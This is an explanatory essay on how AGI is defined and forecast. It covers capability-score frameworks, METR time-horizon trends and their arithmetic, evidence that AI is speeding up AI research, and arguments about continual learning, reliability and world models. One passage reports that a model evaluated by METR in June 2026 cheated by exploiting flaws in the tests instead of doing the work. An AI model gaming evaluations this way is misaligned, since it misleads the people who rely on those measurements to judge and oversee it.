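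Hendrycks and his co-authors took their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. Psychologists built this theory by giving people many different mental tests and working out statistically which scores tend to rise and fall together. It has three layers, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as memory below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Hendrycks and his co-authors use ten broad areas, each worth 10 per cent of the total. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes that they left out six physical or sensory abilities from the theory. Anyone who thinks an AGI should be able to do physical tasks would need a different test.

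| Area (each out of 10) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total (out of 100)** | **27** | **57** |

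The table contains evidence for both Omar and Ruth. The total more than doubled in about two years, while long-term memory storage stayed at zero. That area includes whether a system keeps applying a user's rules and corrections without a reminder, which is almost exactly what Ruth wanted.

In August 2026 the project's website still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the figure of 57 per cent describes a model from 2025 and is not an estimate for Astra.

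The total can also hide a severe weakness in one area. Suppose one system, Steady, scores 90 per cent in every area, while another, Amnesiac, scores 100 per cent in nine areas and zero in long-term memory storage. Both average 90 per cent, but only Steady could learn how an office works and still know it the following week. Amnesiac wouldn't qualify as an AGI, since that requires a total of 100 per cent, but the total can still mislead people about progress. A future model could go from 57 to 90 per cent while still being unable to remember anything new.

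*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) proposes averages that penalise low scores more heavily. One is the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes the result zero. The harmonic mean penalises low scores even more. Fourati calculates a range of averages, from the ordinary mean to the harmonic mean, and then averages those. On this measure, GPT-4 scores 7 per cent and GPT-5 scores 24 per cent, although Fourati starts from 58 per cent for GPT-5 instead of 57.

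This stops strong areas from hiding a weak one, but it makes the result very sensitive to scores close to zero. If Amnesiac improved from 0 to 1 per cent in memory storage, its ordinary average would rise by a tenth of a percentage point, while its geometric mean would jump from 0 to 63 per cent. Fourati avoids zeros by replacing them with a tiny positive number, but the choice of that number affects the result.

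Fourati also argues that the stricter scores agree better with difficult benchmarks. GPT-5 Pro scored about 18 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, the second version of ARC, which is closer to the stricter score of 24 per cent than to 58 per cent. But similar percentages on the two tests don't show much, because their scales have nothing in common.

Using tests made for people also raises a problem of construct validity, meaning how well a test measures the ability it is said to measure. A person's total score is some evidence of their general ability partly because people who are strong in one mental ability tend to be strong in others. GPT-5 doesn't fit this pattern, since it got full marks for mathematics and zero for storing memories.

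A well-educated adult might not score 100 per cent, since the sample questions include ones about the shape of the sulphur tetrafluoride molecule and the role of Iran's Guardian Council. Aguilera Briones praises the definition for naming its comparison group precisely, but notes that it leaves open whether a system only has to answer prompts or must also act on its own.

### Profiles measured against people

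Google DeepMind's proposal of March 2026 would test people and machines on the same tasks and would not produce a single total. Burnell and colleagues divide cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic:

- perception
- generation (producing speech, text or actions)
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition
- executive functions, such as planning and resisting impulses

The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic faculties.

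Learning and memory are listed separately because a system can fail at either one alone. A system that recalls old facts but can't take in a correction has failed at learning, while one that takes in the correction but loses it a week later has failed at memory. Burnell and colleagues leave speed off the list and would measure it separately, because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. *A Definition of AGI* includes speed as one of its ten areas.

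Examiners would first give a system many tasks for each faculty, using private questions and varied formats, and an independent body would check the results. They would then give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a large sample of adults with at least a secondary education. Finally, they would calculate the percentage of those adults the system beats on each faculty. Amnesiac's profile would show nine high scores and one very low one, and nobody would have to choose which kind of average to use to combine them.

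Tools complicate this, because if a system can search the internet, a test of its memory for historical events becomes a test of its ability to search. Burnell and colleagues still prefer to test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because that is what people use. They say the human participants should at least have the same tools.

The framework is still mostly a plan. The profiles in the paper are of hypothetical systems, and Burnell and colleagues say that good tests are especially scarce for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Because learning is on that list, the framework can't yet settle the point that matters most to Ruth. Google launched a public competition to create the missing tests.

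Burnell and colleagues don't name a score at which a system becomes an AGI, but one of their examples is a system that beats the median person on all ten faculties. Most people almost certainly couldn't do that. If the faculties were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would be above the median on all ten (0.5^10 ≈ 0.001). The faculties are related, so the true share is higher.

### Are people general?

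In December 2025 Yann LeCun, who was about to leave his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, said on a podcast that there is "no such thing as general intelligence". In his view, the phrase means human-level intelligence, and human intelligence is highly specialised. Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided?* (2025) quotes his explanation that we seem general to ourselves only because we can't imagine the problems that are beyond us.

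LeCun's main example was chess, which he said people are bad at because they don't have enough memory to search through the possible moves. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, applies this to Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best player in history. Carlsen is good at chess compared with other people, but it isn't particularly hard to write a program that plays much better.

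Chollet had made a similar case in 2019, with better examples. People are very good at finding the shortest route through a few points on a map. When asked for the longest route instead, they do worse than one of the simplest rules a computer could follow, which is to go to the farthest point next. Chollet compares the mind to the body. Human bodies evolved on the savanna and can still climb Everest and swim across lakes, but they could not survive on Venus.

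Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect". According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, Hassabis accused LeCun of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, and called brains "extremely general". He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent, but argued that a general system could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He said that human brains and AI foundation models approximate such a system. He found it amazing that people had invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

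The argument from theory is the weaker part of this reply. A 1980s home computer could also run any program, given unlimited time and memory, and nobody thinks it was generally intelligent. Goldfeder and colleagues similarly argue that people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems because their time, memory and attention are finite. Hassabis's argument from invention is much stronger. Evolution never selected people for designing airliners, so they can clearly go far beyond the tasks that shaped them. Chollet agrees, and Goldfeder and colleagues partly agree, since they call human adaptability incredible.

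If LeCun is right, universal intelligence is a poor standard for human-level AI. Legg and Hutter themselves wondered whether people would score much higher on it than some machine learning algorithms. His argument is a weaker objection to definitions that compare systems with people, because those definitions don't require unlimited generality. *The Relativity of AGI* goes further than either side and argues that generality has no meaning until someone specifies the tasks, how often each comes up and what resources the system may use.

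Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace AGI with what they call Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence. Such a system could learn to exceed people at anything important they do, and also take on useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure it by how quickly it adapts to new tasks, which they consider easier than testing it on everything. But somebody would still have to decide which tasks are important, as with the Levels of AGI.

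## How do people argue from the direction of progress?

Omar's remark that AI keeps finishing longer tasks summarizes a five-step argument, and each step needs a linking premise. Others make the same argument using benchmark scores, computing power or company revenue.

| Step | Omar's version | Linking premise |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a quantity | The length of task a model can finish | The quantity tracks general ability |
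| Measure it over several generations of models | Measurements from GPT-2 in 2019 onwards | The test measures the same thing in old models and new ones |
| Fit a trend | The length doubles every few months | The curve describes a real regularity and doesn't depend much on the tasks or the starting year |
| Extend the trend | Month-long tasks within a few years | Whatever drove the growth will continue |
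| Connect the result to AGI | A system that can do a month of work is an AGI, or will soon help to build one | The tested tasks are enough like other human work, or at least like AI research |

Ruth could accept the first four steps and reject the last, because a system might finish month-long programming jobs and still forget her filing system every night.

### METR's time horizon

Omar's figures come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) because it is hard to tell what a benchmark score means in practice. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario "AI 2027", as calling the measure the "best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

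METR begins with a suite of tasks. The version it adopted in January 2026 has 228, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has full instructions and a result that a program can check. A long task also has to be a single piece of work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem. A thousand one-hour maths problems would not count as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at the same time.

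METR then pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, METR counts it as a two-hour task. The professionals have never seen the project, and METR compares them to new hires or freelancers. Someone who knew the project would be faster. METR mostly estimates the lengths of the longest tasks. When it published *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more.

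The AI gets six attempts at each task. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which predicts the chance of success from the human time:

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = b × log₂(h ÷ t)

Here t is the length of the task, p is the chance that the AI completes it, and h is the 50 per cent time horizon. When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero and p is 50 per cent. The number b measures how quickly p falls as tasks get longer.

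METR's time horizons for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, were about 12 hours at 50 per cent and 70 minutes at 80 per cent. Those two points determine the curve. Going from 70 minutes to 12 hours takes about 3.4 doublings, over which the odds of success fall from four to one to even, so b is about 0.41. The curve gives Opus 4.6 a 40 per cent chance of finishing a 24-hour task, an 18 per cent chance of finishing a 160-hour one, and a 99 per cent chance only for tasks of about 20 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99 per cent horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, so the 20-second figure is only a rough guide.

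A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person about two hours, though people often take it to mean that the model works alone for that long. AI agents usually finish a task several times faster than a person would. Their chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each one. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

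The speed of growth depends on which years and which tasks METR includes:

| Period | Doubling time, suite of March 2025 | Doubling time, suite of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (using the old estimates for the earliest models) |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Doubling every 196 days means multiplying by about 3.6 in a year, while doubling every 89 days means multiplying by about 17. The new tasks made the trend steeper because they lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 per cent and raised GPT-5's by 55 per cent. METR considers the new suite better, but accepts that the trend is somewhat sensitive to the mix of tasks.

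### From a week of work to a month

The Huxiu article's two figures for GPT-6 Astra, 12 hours and 70 minutes, match METR's for Claude Opus 4.6, so the article probably attached an older model's results to Astra. METR's old suite could not have measured Astra well anyway, because the suite's readings above 16 hours are unreliable.

In November 2026, METR added longer tasks to its suite (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the update found Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Most of the human completion times in the new suite are still estimates.

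Suppose Omar wants to know when AI will be able to do a month of work, or about 160 hours. The calculation is:

months to wait = doubling time × log₂(160 ÷ current horizon in hours)

| Starting point | Doublings needed | If the horizon doubles every four months | If it doubles every seven months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours (Opus 4.6 at 50 per cent) | 3.7 | 15 months | 26 months |
| 70 minutes (Opus 4.6 at 80 per cent) | 7.1 | 28 months | 50 months |
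| 40 hours (Astra, taking a work week literally) | 2 | 8 months | 14 months |

The Opus 4.6 rows, counted from February 2026, give dates between spring 2027 and spring 2030. The Astra row, counted from its release in September 2026, gives dates between spring and late autumn 2027. A software firm might accept a system that succeeds half the time if it can check the work cheaply. Otherwise, it would have to wait at least a year longer for an 80 per cent success rate, and might well want a higher one.

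The starting point is also uncertain. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives METR's 95 per cent confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon as 5.3 to 66 hours. Even if everyone agreed on a four-month doubling time, the wait at a 50 per cent success rate could be from 5 to 20 months.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Omar can argue that a system that can do a month of programming would speed up AI research, and that faster research would supply whatever is still missing. This argument doesn't require the system to be an AGI, only to be good at one occupation.

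The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, where METR staff spent eleven weeks in the autumn of 2026 studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

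Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports growth in Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the score has grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the acceleration.

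Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The public case therefore rests mainly on one index of benchmark scores and METR's statement that more evidence exists.

Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't involved in the assessment, thinks a doubled pace implies something much bigger. Her argument, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), goes like this:

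1. A model's capability depends on computing power multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. If computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress rises only with the square root of labour, so labour must have become four to nine times as productive.
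3. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Keeping up the new pace therefore takes still more labour, and the speed-up by now may be about tenfold.

Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelvefold. Cotra writes that if the acceleration keeps compounding, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

The square root also weakens that conclusion, because in the same model, doubling the pace of algorithmic progress again would take four times as much labour unless the company also had more computing power for experiments. So the extrapolation depends on AI labour growing very fast. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

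Workers' estimates also need care, because someone can work much faster without producing much more of value. In a survey of AI use, METR (2026) asked about speed and value separately, since people may spend the time they save on extra tasks that weren't worth doing before. Anthropic's contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. Thomas Kwa of METR infers that individual researchers are probably more than twice as productive, though some of his colleagues disagree. A commenter on his post wrote that AI let their team test more product ideas, but that they found good ones about as often as before.

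OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", able to carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It also warned that research has many potential bottlenecks, so overall progress probably wouldn't keep pace with OpenAI's own measures of coding and experiments.

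OpenAI's follow-up in November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), was less encouraging about the intern. OpenAI's agents could sometimes finish a job of several days, but in October they completed only 46 per cent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, though this was double the share in March. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that they succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks involving monitoring a training run but failed at 75 per cent of those involving writing inference code, which runs a finished model.

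### How good have the forecasts been?

People who extrapolate have a good recent record, and their errors have often been underestimates. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that the longest 50 per cent horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, a little above what the long-run trend implied, and gave a 20 per cent chance that it would exceed 40 hours. By early March she thought her software forecasts were much too conservative, and by November Astra's horizon was about 40 hours.

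Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of such predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, published in October 2026. The public and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments) missed by the most. AI experts came closer but still expected too little, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic would together reach 90 billion dollars in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they passed 100 billion in July. Todd had expected models to score 32 per cent on FrontierMath by the end of the year, but they reached 94 per cent by September.

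But 18 months is a single period of fast growth, when anyone who habitually guesses high will seem accurate. The year before, some high guesses were wrong. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, recalled fairly compelling arguments that models might reach an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of a little over two hours.

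"AI 2027", a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research and superintelligence soon follows, has proved too fast in some respects and too slow in others. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, then gave AGI an even chance of arriving by 2028, but by November 2025 he was saying about 2030. One reason for doubt was the scenario's steepest curve, on which the 80 per cent horizon reached four hours at the end of 2025. In the comments on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), one reader called GPT-5's 25 minutes strong evidence against that curve. GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released that December, reached only 55 minutes.

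By contrast, Mowshowitz judges that the doubled pace of research METR found at Anthropic came several months earlier than in the scenario. The scenario therefore had task length growing too fast and research speeding up too slowly. This is a problem for anyone who uses task length to predict when research will speed up. Kwa built a simpler version of the group's forecasting model in February 2026. It put the automation of 99 per cent of AI research in about 2032, according to the summary in METR's *Notes*.

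None of these results tests the last step of Omar's argument. Forecasters can score a prediction about FrontierMath when the results come in, but to score one about AGI they would first have to agree on what counts as AGI.

### Is task length the right quantity?

Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects that AI capability has no scale on which equal steps mean equal improvements. One degree Celsius is the same increase in temperature anywhere on the scale, but nobody knows whether going from one-hour tasks to two-hour tasks is as big an improvement as going from ten-hour tasks to twenty-hour tasks, or a much bigger one. If Lewis is right, we can tell from the data that one model is better than another, but not whether progress is exponential or speeding up.

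William Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how hard METR's tasks are for AI and compared this with how long they take people. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. A model could therefore progress from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks much more easily than from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

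Growth sped up after models left the easy stretch, so this is not a good explanation of the trend. On METR's January 2026 figures, the horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, doubling about every five and a half months. From there to Astra's work week, it doubled about every three and a half months, though on a different suite. Lewis's objection still applies to claims about how much better the models have become. Omar can avoid it by predicting only when a system will finish tasks of a particular length.

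He still needs a reliable measurement, and cheating makes that harder to get. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated, for example by exploiting flaws in the tests instead of doing the work. R&D World reports that counting the cheating as failure gave a horizon of 11.3 hours, leaving those attempts out gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. With a four-month doubling time, Sol was 15 months away from a month of work by the first figure, 5 months away by the second, and already past it by the third. METR (2026) did not consider any of the three a robust measurement.

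Omar would reach a different conclusion about which model is ahead if he chose other quantities. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, OpenAI's Astra scored 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics part but trailed Fable by 164 to 167 on software engineering.

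### Tidy tasks and real jobs

METR's tasks are more clearly defined than most jobs. They don't involve colleagues, and a program can check whether the result is right. METR warns that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do eight hours of an experienced professional's work. It also asked maintainers of software projects to review code written by AI agents that had passed automatic tests. The maintainers would have rejected about half of it.

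If Astra has a 40-hour horizon and its success rate falls with task length as Opus 4.6's did, it should finish about 82 per cent of three-hour tasks. In OpenAI's figures, which are only roughly comparable, its agents finished 46 per cent of research tasks of about that length. OpenAI's staff know their own code, so a job that takes them three hours might take one of METR's contractors 12 hours. But under the same assumptions, Astra should finish 67 per cent of even 12-hour tasks.

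The investor Ramez Naam found a larger gap. Faisal reports that Naam used internal data from Google DeepMind and OpenAI to estimate 80 per cent horizons on real work of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long respectively, or roughly 5 and 11 hours. If Omar started from 16 minutes, he would have to wait 37 to 65 months for AI that could do a month of work at 80 per cent reliability.

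Omar's best reply is that a fixed gap is only a delay. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, though for tasks of different lengths. If real work lags METR's tasks by a factor of 41 but improves at the same rate, it is a little over five doublings behind, or about 19 months at the current pace. That delay is long for an investor but not for a government planning for the 2030s. The reply fails if the gap is growing, and Naam argues that real-world ability is falling further behind the path in "AI 2027".

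Revenue avoids part of this problem, because customers pay for AI to use in messy, real workplaces. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculates that the revenue of leading AI companies (excluding Google's Gemini) grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8 times in early 2026. That growth is hard to explain if the models are good only at tests. But revenue also rises when more people buy the same product, so it reflects wider adoption as well as the models' ability.

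### Could the growth run out?

Every exponential trend in the physical world ends eventually, and the early part of an S-shaped curve looks like an exponential. METR doesn't fit an S-shaped curve because it has seen no sign of slowing, and because small differences in the early data would lead to very different estimates of where the curve levels off. That is a fair reason for not guessing where the growth will stop, but it isn't evidence that the growth will reach 160 hours.

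*METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, gives a reason to expect a slowdown soon. Much of the recent growth came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. A company that uses 5 per cent of its computing power for this can increase the amount tenfold without buying more chips, but one that already uses 50 per cent can only double it. The essay forecast slower growth in 2026 or 2027, but still gave a median of three years to AGI. METR's November figure of 3.6 months shows no slowdown yet.

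Better algorithms could make up for scarcer computing power, which is why the evidence from Anthropic matters so much to this dispute. But researchers also need computing power to test new algorithms, so a shortage would slow algorithmic progress too.

Data may be the tighter limit. Reinforcement learning works best in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check each answer and generate as much feedback as training requires. As Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains, it is harder to use where success is vague or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. METR's update included one such task, designing new AI evaluations, and METR's staff didn't consider any of the models' designs useful. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", up from a year earlier, when every model was clearly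 below it. But METR has too few such tasks to fit a trend.

This matters for Omar's claim that AI will soon improve itself. An AI system can write code and run experiments around the clock, but if it can't tell which experiments are worth running, people still have to choose them, as they do at OpenAI.

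## How do people argue from what current systems lack?

Ruth's complaint about the filing system is a fact about today's models. It supports a conclusion about AGI only as part of a longer argument:

1. General intelligence requires a particular ability, such as learning on the job.
2. Current systems don't have that ability.
3. More of the same training won't supply it.

Omar can dispute any of these steps. He can say that a model with good notes can manage without the ability, that the model has the ability but the test failed to detect it, or that other missing abilities appeared once companies trained their models for longer.

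The argument's strength also depends on what Ruth is claiming. If she claims only that the ability is absent now, one good test can support her, though next month's model may make the result out of date. If she claims that it will come slowly, she is making a forecast and needs evidence about the pace of research. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, made such a forecast on the Dwarkesh Podcast in October 2025, saying that AGI was still a decade away because the remaining problems were tractable but difficult. If she claims that the ability cannot come by this route, she needs to identify something in the design or training that prevents it and that more data and computing power would not change.

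Critics often show that current systems lack an ability and then conclude that the approach behind them can't produce it, without explaining why. They also disagree about which approach they are rejecting. In The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*, Chollet rejects the belief that simply making models larger will produce AGI. Others doubt that any system built around an LLM can reach it. If a new way of training LLMs led to AGI, Chollet could be right and the others wrong.

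### Learning on the job

The best-known version of Ruth's complaint comes from Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), he called continual learning a "huge bottleneck". He had spent more than a hundred hours building small LLM tools to help produce the podcast. Patel rejects the idea that big companies make little use of LLMs because their managers are stodgy. He thinks it is hard to get ordinary human labour out of the models. He compares using them to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and leaving written advice for the next one.

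The usual explanation is that training sets a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, and that these stay fixed while customers use it. A company could keep training the model on each customer's corrections, but this tends to damage it. In *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, 张 reports a discussion of the problem among three researchers, whom Patel brought together for *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026). Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at Baseten, said that after hundreds of small updates a model starts to lose general abilities it learned earlier, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Reinforcement learning changes the weights much less, so it preserves more of the old abilities but adds little new knowledge.

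This cause could support a claim of impossibility, but the three researchers didn't make one. They expect companies to go from releasing a new model every three months to every week, then every day, then every hour. O'Neill's example was the software company Cursor, which tests an updated version of its coding model every five hours and releases it if it has improved. Those updates wouldn't satisfy Ruth, because they improve one model for everybody and don't teach it her firm's filing system. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, goes further than the three researchers and calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. He has a stake in being right, because he has co-founded a company to build agents that learn continuously.

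In a Dwarkesh Podcast essay of December 2025, Patel predicted that AI companies would probably release something they called continual learning in 2026. He thought it would be real progress, but that reaching the human level might take another five to ten years. By November 2026 he had changed his forecast for AI as a whole. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects superintelligence by 2030, whereas earlier that year he would have said it was at least most of a decade away. Eleven days later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he still held that missing learning abilities make models less productive, and called it "totally wrong" to think that a system like GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work.

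So Patel now agrees with Ruth and Omar. He still thinks current systems have the deficit but no longer thinks it implies a long wait, because he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months.

Zvi Mowshowitz instead objected to the first step of the argument. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, he replied that LLMs could transform the economy without continual learning, because people would arrange work around what the models can do. There is now some evidence that notes can partly substitute for continual learning. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes agents that play the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 and keep files of the rules they have confirmed, the hypotheses they have ruled out and programs they might reuse. The agents scored 75.56 per cent without any training of their weights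 on the test games. But the whole test lasted nine hours, and Ruth needs an assistant who will still know the filing system next year.

### Learning from few examples

LLMs learn from far more language than people do, as the psychologist Michael C. Frank pointed out in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (2023). A child has heard perhaps 100 million words by the early teens. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), roughly 150,000 times as much. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and called this fundamental.

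The comparison is a little unfair to the models, since the child inherits a brain that evolution shaped over hundreds of millions of years. It also combines two kinds of efficiency, because a model may need an enormous amount of data in training and then learn a new task from very little. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the typical human player on 96 per cent of the levels, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC tests. The foundation reported that it had been wrong to expect people to keep their lead in this kind of efficiency even after AI could finish the games.

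The question of training remains open, and Mithil Vakde thinks it is the most important problem in AI. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, he describes training a small transformer, the type of network behind LLMs, from scratch on only about a thousand ARC puzzles, which took an hour and a half on one graphics card. This suggests that transformers can learn something useful from little data, at least for puzzles on coloured grids, but the model's score of 44 per cent is less than half that of the best LLMs.

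An AGI may not need to use training data efficiently. A company that can buy or generate as much data as it likes may not care how much its system needs. Inefficiency matters more for work with few examples to learn from, such as treating a rare disease.

### Reliability

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that current systems are brittle because they are built to produce plausible language, while people weigh reasons and the consequences of a mistake. They describe an experiment in which people and LLMs judged how trustworthy news sources were under identical conditions. The final ratings often agreed. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models gave confident answers even when the uncertainty was flagged in the material. The study dates from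 2025, so it is better evidence about the proposed cause than about how often Astra makes this mistake.

Yann LeCun has given a more mathematical reason to expect unreliability to last. LLMs produce text one piece at a time, so a mistake can throw off everything that follows. If a system gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, it finishes 100 steps without a mistake only about 37 per cent of the time (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37), and it almost never finishes 1,000 without one.

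LeCun's calculation assumes that neither the system nor anyone else catches its mistakes. ARC Prize (2025) describes refinement loops, in which a system proposes an answer, checks it against the examples and tries again. Adding such a loop to Google's Gemini 3 Pro raised its score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31 to 54 per cent, and the cost from 81 cents to about 31 dollars a task. If unchecked errors accumulated as the calculation implies, the time horizons in Omar's trend could hardly have grown from minutes to a work week.

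But a refinement loop needs something to check its answers against. A mathematician can run a proof through Lean, a program that verifies each step, but no program can verify advice on whether to close a factory. ARC Prize concluded in 2025 that AI could reliably automate a task if the model already had enough knowledge of the subject and the task gave feedback that a computer could verify. Ruth's argument is still plausible where either is missing. In the discussion that 张 reports, John Schulman, another co-founder of OpenAI, said that new models amaze people at first but seem dim after a while. He expects this to happen more times than people think, because the models lack judgement.

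### Models of the physical world

LeCun objects to LLMs mainly because they learn about the world from text. A world model, in his sense, lets a system predict what will happen if it acts, so that it can plan. Someone pushing a glass towards the edge of a table knows that it will fall and probably break, but can't predict where each splinter will land. A program that tries to predict every pixel of a video gets stuck on unpredictable details like these. LeCun wants systems that predict a simplified description of the scene instead, and he left Meta to start a company that builds them.

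He supports this by comparing children with LLMs. He estimates that a four-year-old has taken in at least as much data through the eyes as the largest LLMs get from text. If he is right, the child's advantage seems to come more from better data than from more efficient learning. But blind children also learn to talk and reason, so the amount of visual data can't be the whole explanation.

Robots would be the natural test. In November 2026, on Patel's podcast episode *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Ege Erdil predicted that within a year AI would control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed. Erdil is not pessimistic about AI, yet he still expected this to take up to a year, which shows how far physical skill has lagged behind mathematics. Beren Millidge, another researcher in 张's report, thinks AI might excel on every benchmark and still never fully close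 the gap between simulation and reality.

### What happened to the ARC scores

The ARC tests provide the longest public record of an ability that AI was claimed to lack. Chollet designed them to show that AI could not work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples, and LLMs did poorly on them for years.

| Date | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0% (GPT-3) | | |
| May 2024 | 5% (GPT-4o) | | |
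| December 2024 | 75.7% (o3) | | |
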